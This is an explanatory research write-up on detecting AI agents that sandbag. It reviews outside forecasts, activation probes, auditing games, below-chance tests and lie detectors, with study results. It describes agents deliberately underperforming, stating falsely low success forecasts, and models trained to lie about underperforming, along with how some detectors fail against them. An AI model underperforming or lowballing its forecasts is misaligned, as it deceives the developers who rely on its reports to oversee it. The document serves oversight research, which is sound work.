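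One model's success rates can show which tasks are harder for another model without showing how often the other model will succeed. Two open models' success rates on 500 coding tasks had a correlation of 0.86, but a correlation can be that high even if one model succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the other on nearly every task. The developer therefore has to adjust for the agent's ability before concluding that its forecast is too low.

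An outside forecast also can't tell lowballing from underconfidence, because it doesn't show what the agent believes. If the agent has always sandbagged, its past success rate and any outside forecast based on it will be 40% too. The method could work better if the agent holds back only on some tasks. The developer could estimate the agent's ability from work where it has no reason to underperform, estimate each task's difficulty from other agents' results, and look for tasks where the agent does much worse than expected. A real weakness would produce the same pattern, so this would identify tasks to investigate but wouldn't prove that the agent held back on them.

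### Reading the model's activations

A developer with access to a model's internals can estimate its chance of success without relying on what it says. As the model processes a question, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, trained on past results to recognize which patterns of activation come before success. It can predict the outcome from the activations before the model writes anything.

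In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on maths and coding problems. For a small maths model, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the question. But the simple probes did worse as models reasoned for longer. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on maths rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe brought the AUROC back up to 0.76. The weaker performance of simple probes is a concern for agents, which usually reason a lot between reading a task and finishing it.

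Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects. The probes predicted success on questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals better than the models' stated confidence did, but were close to chance on school-level maths word problems. Training a fairly good probe took as few as 160 trivia questions.

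Other studies report similar accuracy. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), probes predicted whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed with 60% to 76% accuracy before the model had written any of it. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy using the activations at the first token (a word or word fragment) of the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, had an AUROC of 0.76. Only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong, so the figure is imprecise.

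The evidence for agents is mixed. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop small agents that were about to fail at crafting and shopping tasks. After the first step, the probes predicted failure about as well as a predictor based on the agents' behaviour did two or three steps later. In the best case, stopping early reduced the text the agents generated by 60%, with a target of letting 90% of successful attempts finish.

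*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* suggests that much of this apparent foresight may come from recognising hard tasks. Probes had an average AUROC of only 0.51 when the paper compared successful and failed attempts at the same coding task. This matters less for a forecast made before the work starts, because that forecast is about the agent's average chance on the task. But if the probe is mainly recognising hard tasks, an outsider could do the same without access to the model.

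Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. Overall, these predictions were about as accurate as those made from the model's own activations. On questions that only one of the two models got right, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. A model's activations therefore seem to contain only a little private information about whether it will answer correctly.

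A probe trained on results has the same weakness as the outside forecast. It estimates how often the agent will succeed, which may differ from what the agent believes. If it was trained on attempts in which the agent sandbagged, it will predict 40%. A probe trained on the agent's beliefs might be more useful for detecting lowballing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before an answer explained 39% of the variation in one model's stated confidence, although they barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59).

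A developer could train such a probe on forecasts the agent makes when low numbers bring no benefit, then use it when they do. If the probe estimated 70% while the agent stated 40%, that would be evidence of lowballing. None of these studies tried this. With only 39% of the variation explained, the developer would probably have to average the probe's estimates over many tasks. The probe could also stop working if training changed the agent's activations.

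### Tests for deliberate underperformance

To find an agent's best performance, a developer has to overcome any attempt to hold back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested how well people can do this. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to find those two.

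At first, the second team could read the models' outputs, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and suspecting all three ordinary models. Once it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. The results for each method follow, including some from analysis after the game.

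| Method | What it found |
|---|---|
| Reading outputs | Missed one sandbagger and cast suspicion on ordinary models |
| Prompting for better performance | Raised some ordinary models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Deception probes | Correctly indicated one sandbagger, but also gave false alarms |
| Training on one correct demonstration | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but sometimes improved ordinary models |

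Training on a demonstration is the most promising way to handle the agent that states 40% and achieves 40%. A developer could train a copy on one correct bug fix and see whether its success rate rises to 70%. But the size of the rise isn't a reliable measure of hidden ability. One sandbagger's score rose by about 35 points, although it had been underperforming by only 13, and an ordinary model gained ten points on a difficult science test. So the developer would need to know how much the same training helps a comparable model that is already doing its best. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the sandbaggers in their game may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

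Neuropsychologists have a different test for people who may be faking a memory problem. On questions with two possible answers, someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. Someone who does significantly worse than that must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. The test misses most people who fake a problem, because few score that badly, but a score well below chance is strong evidence of faking.

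Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, telling them to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, but they could avoid right answers, since they scored as low as 2% to 3% when asked to pick the least likely answer. Cacioli suggests checking whether a model changes which answer positions it favours, which would have exposed the third model. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), cautions that a more sophisticated model might evade that check too.

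A model that avoids right answers could still pass the below-chance test if it avoided only some of them. An agent that gets 40% on ten-option questions when it could get 70% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The test is also little help for tasks such as fixing a bug, which have no useful chance level.

Lie detectors seem better suited to lowballing, since they are meant to flag statements the model believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. The detectors generally worked well when prompts told models to lie. But on 13 models trained to lie, including some that underperformed at maths and denied it, two detectors fell from 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A probe that read the model's activations as it answered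 "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 isn't enough to judge individual forecasts. If one forecast in ten is a lowball, and the detector correctly classifies 65% of honest forecasts and 65% of lowballs, only about 17% of the forecasts it flags would be lowballs. The study also didn't test lies as subtle as stating 40% instead of 70%.

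Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex without any sense that it is false. Either could happen to an agent trained on the surprise bonus. A lie detector would then find no lie, even though the reward had caused the low forecasts, so the developer would have to compare the agent with a copy trained without the bonus.
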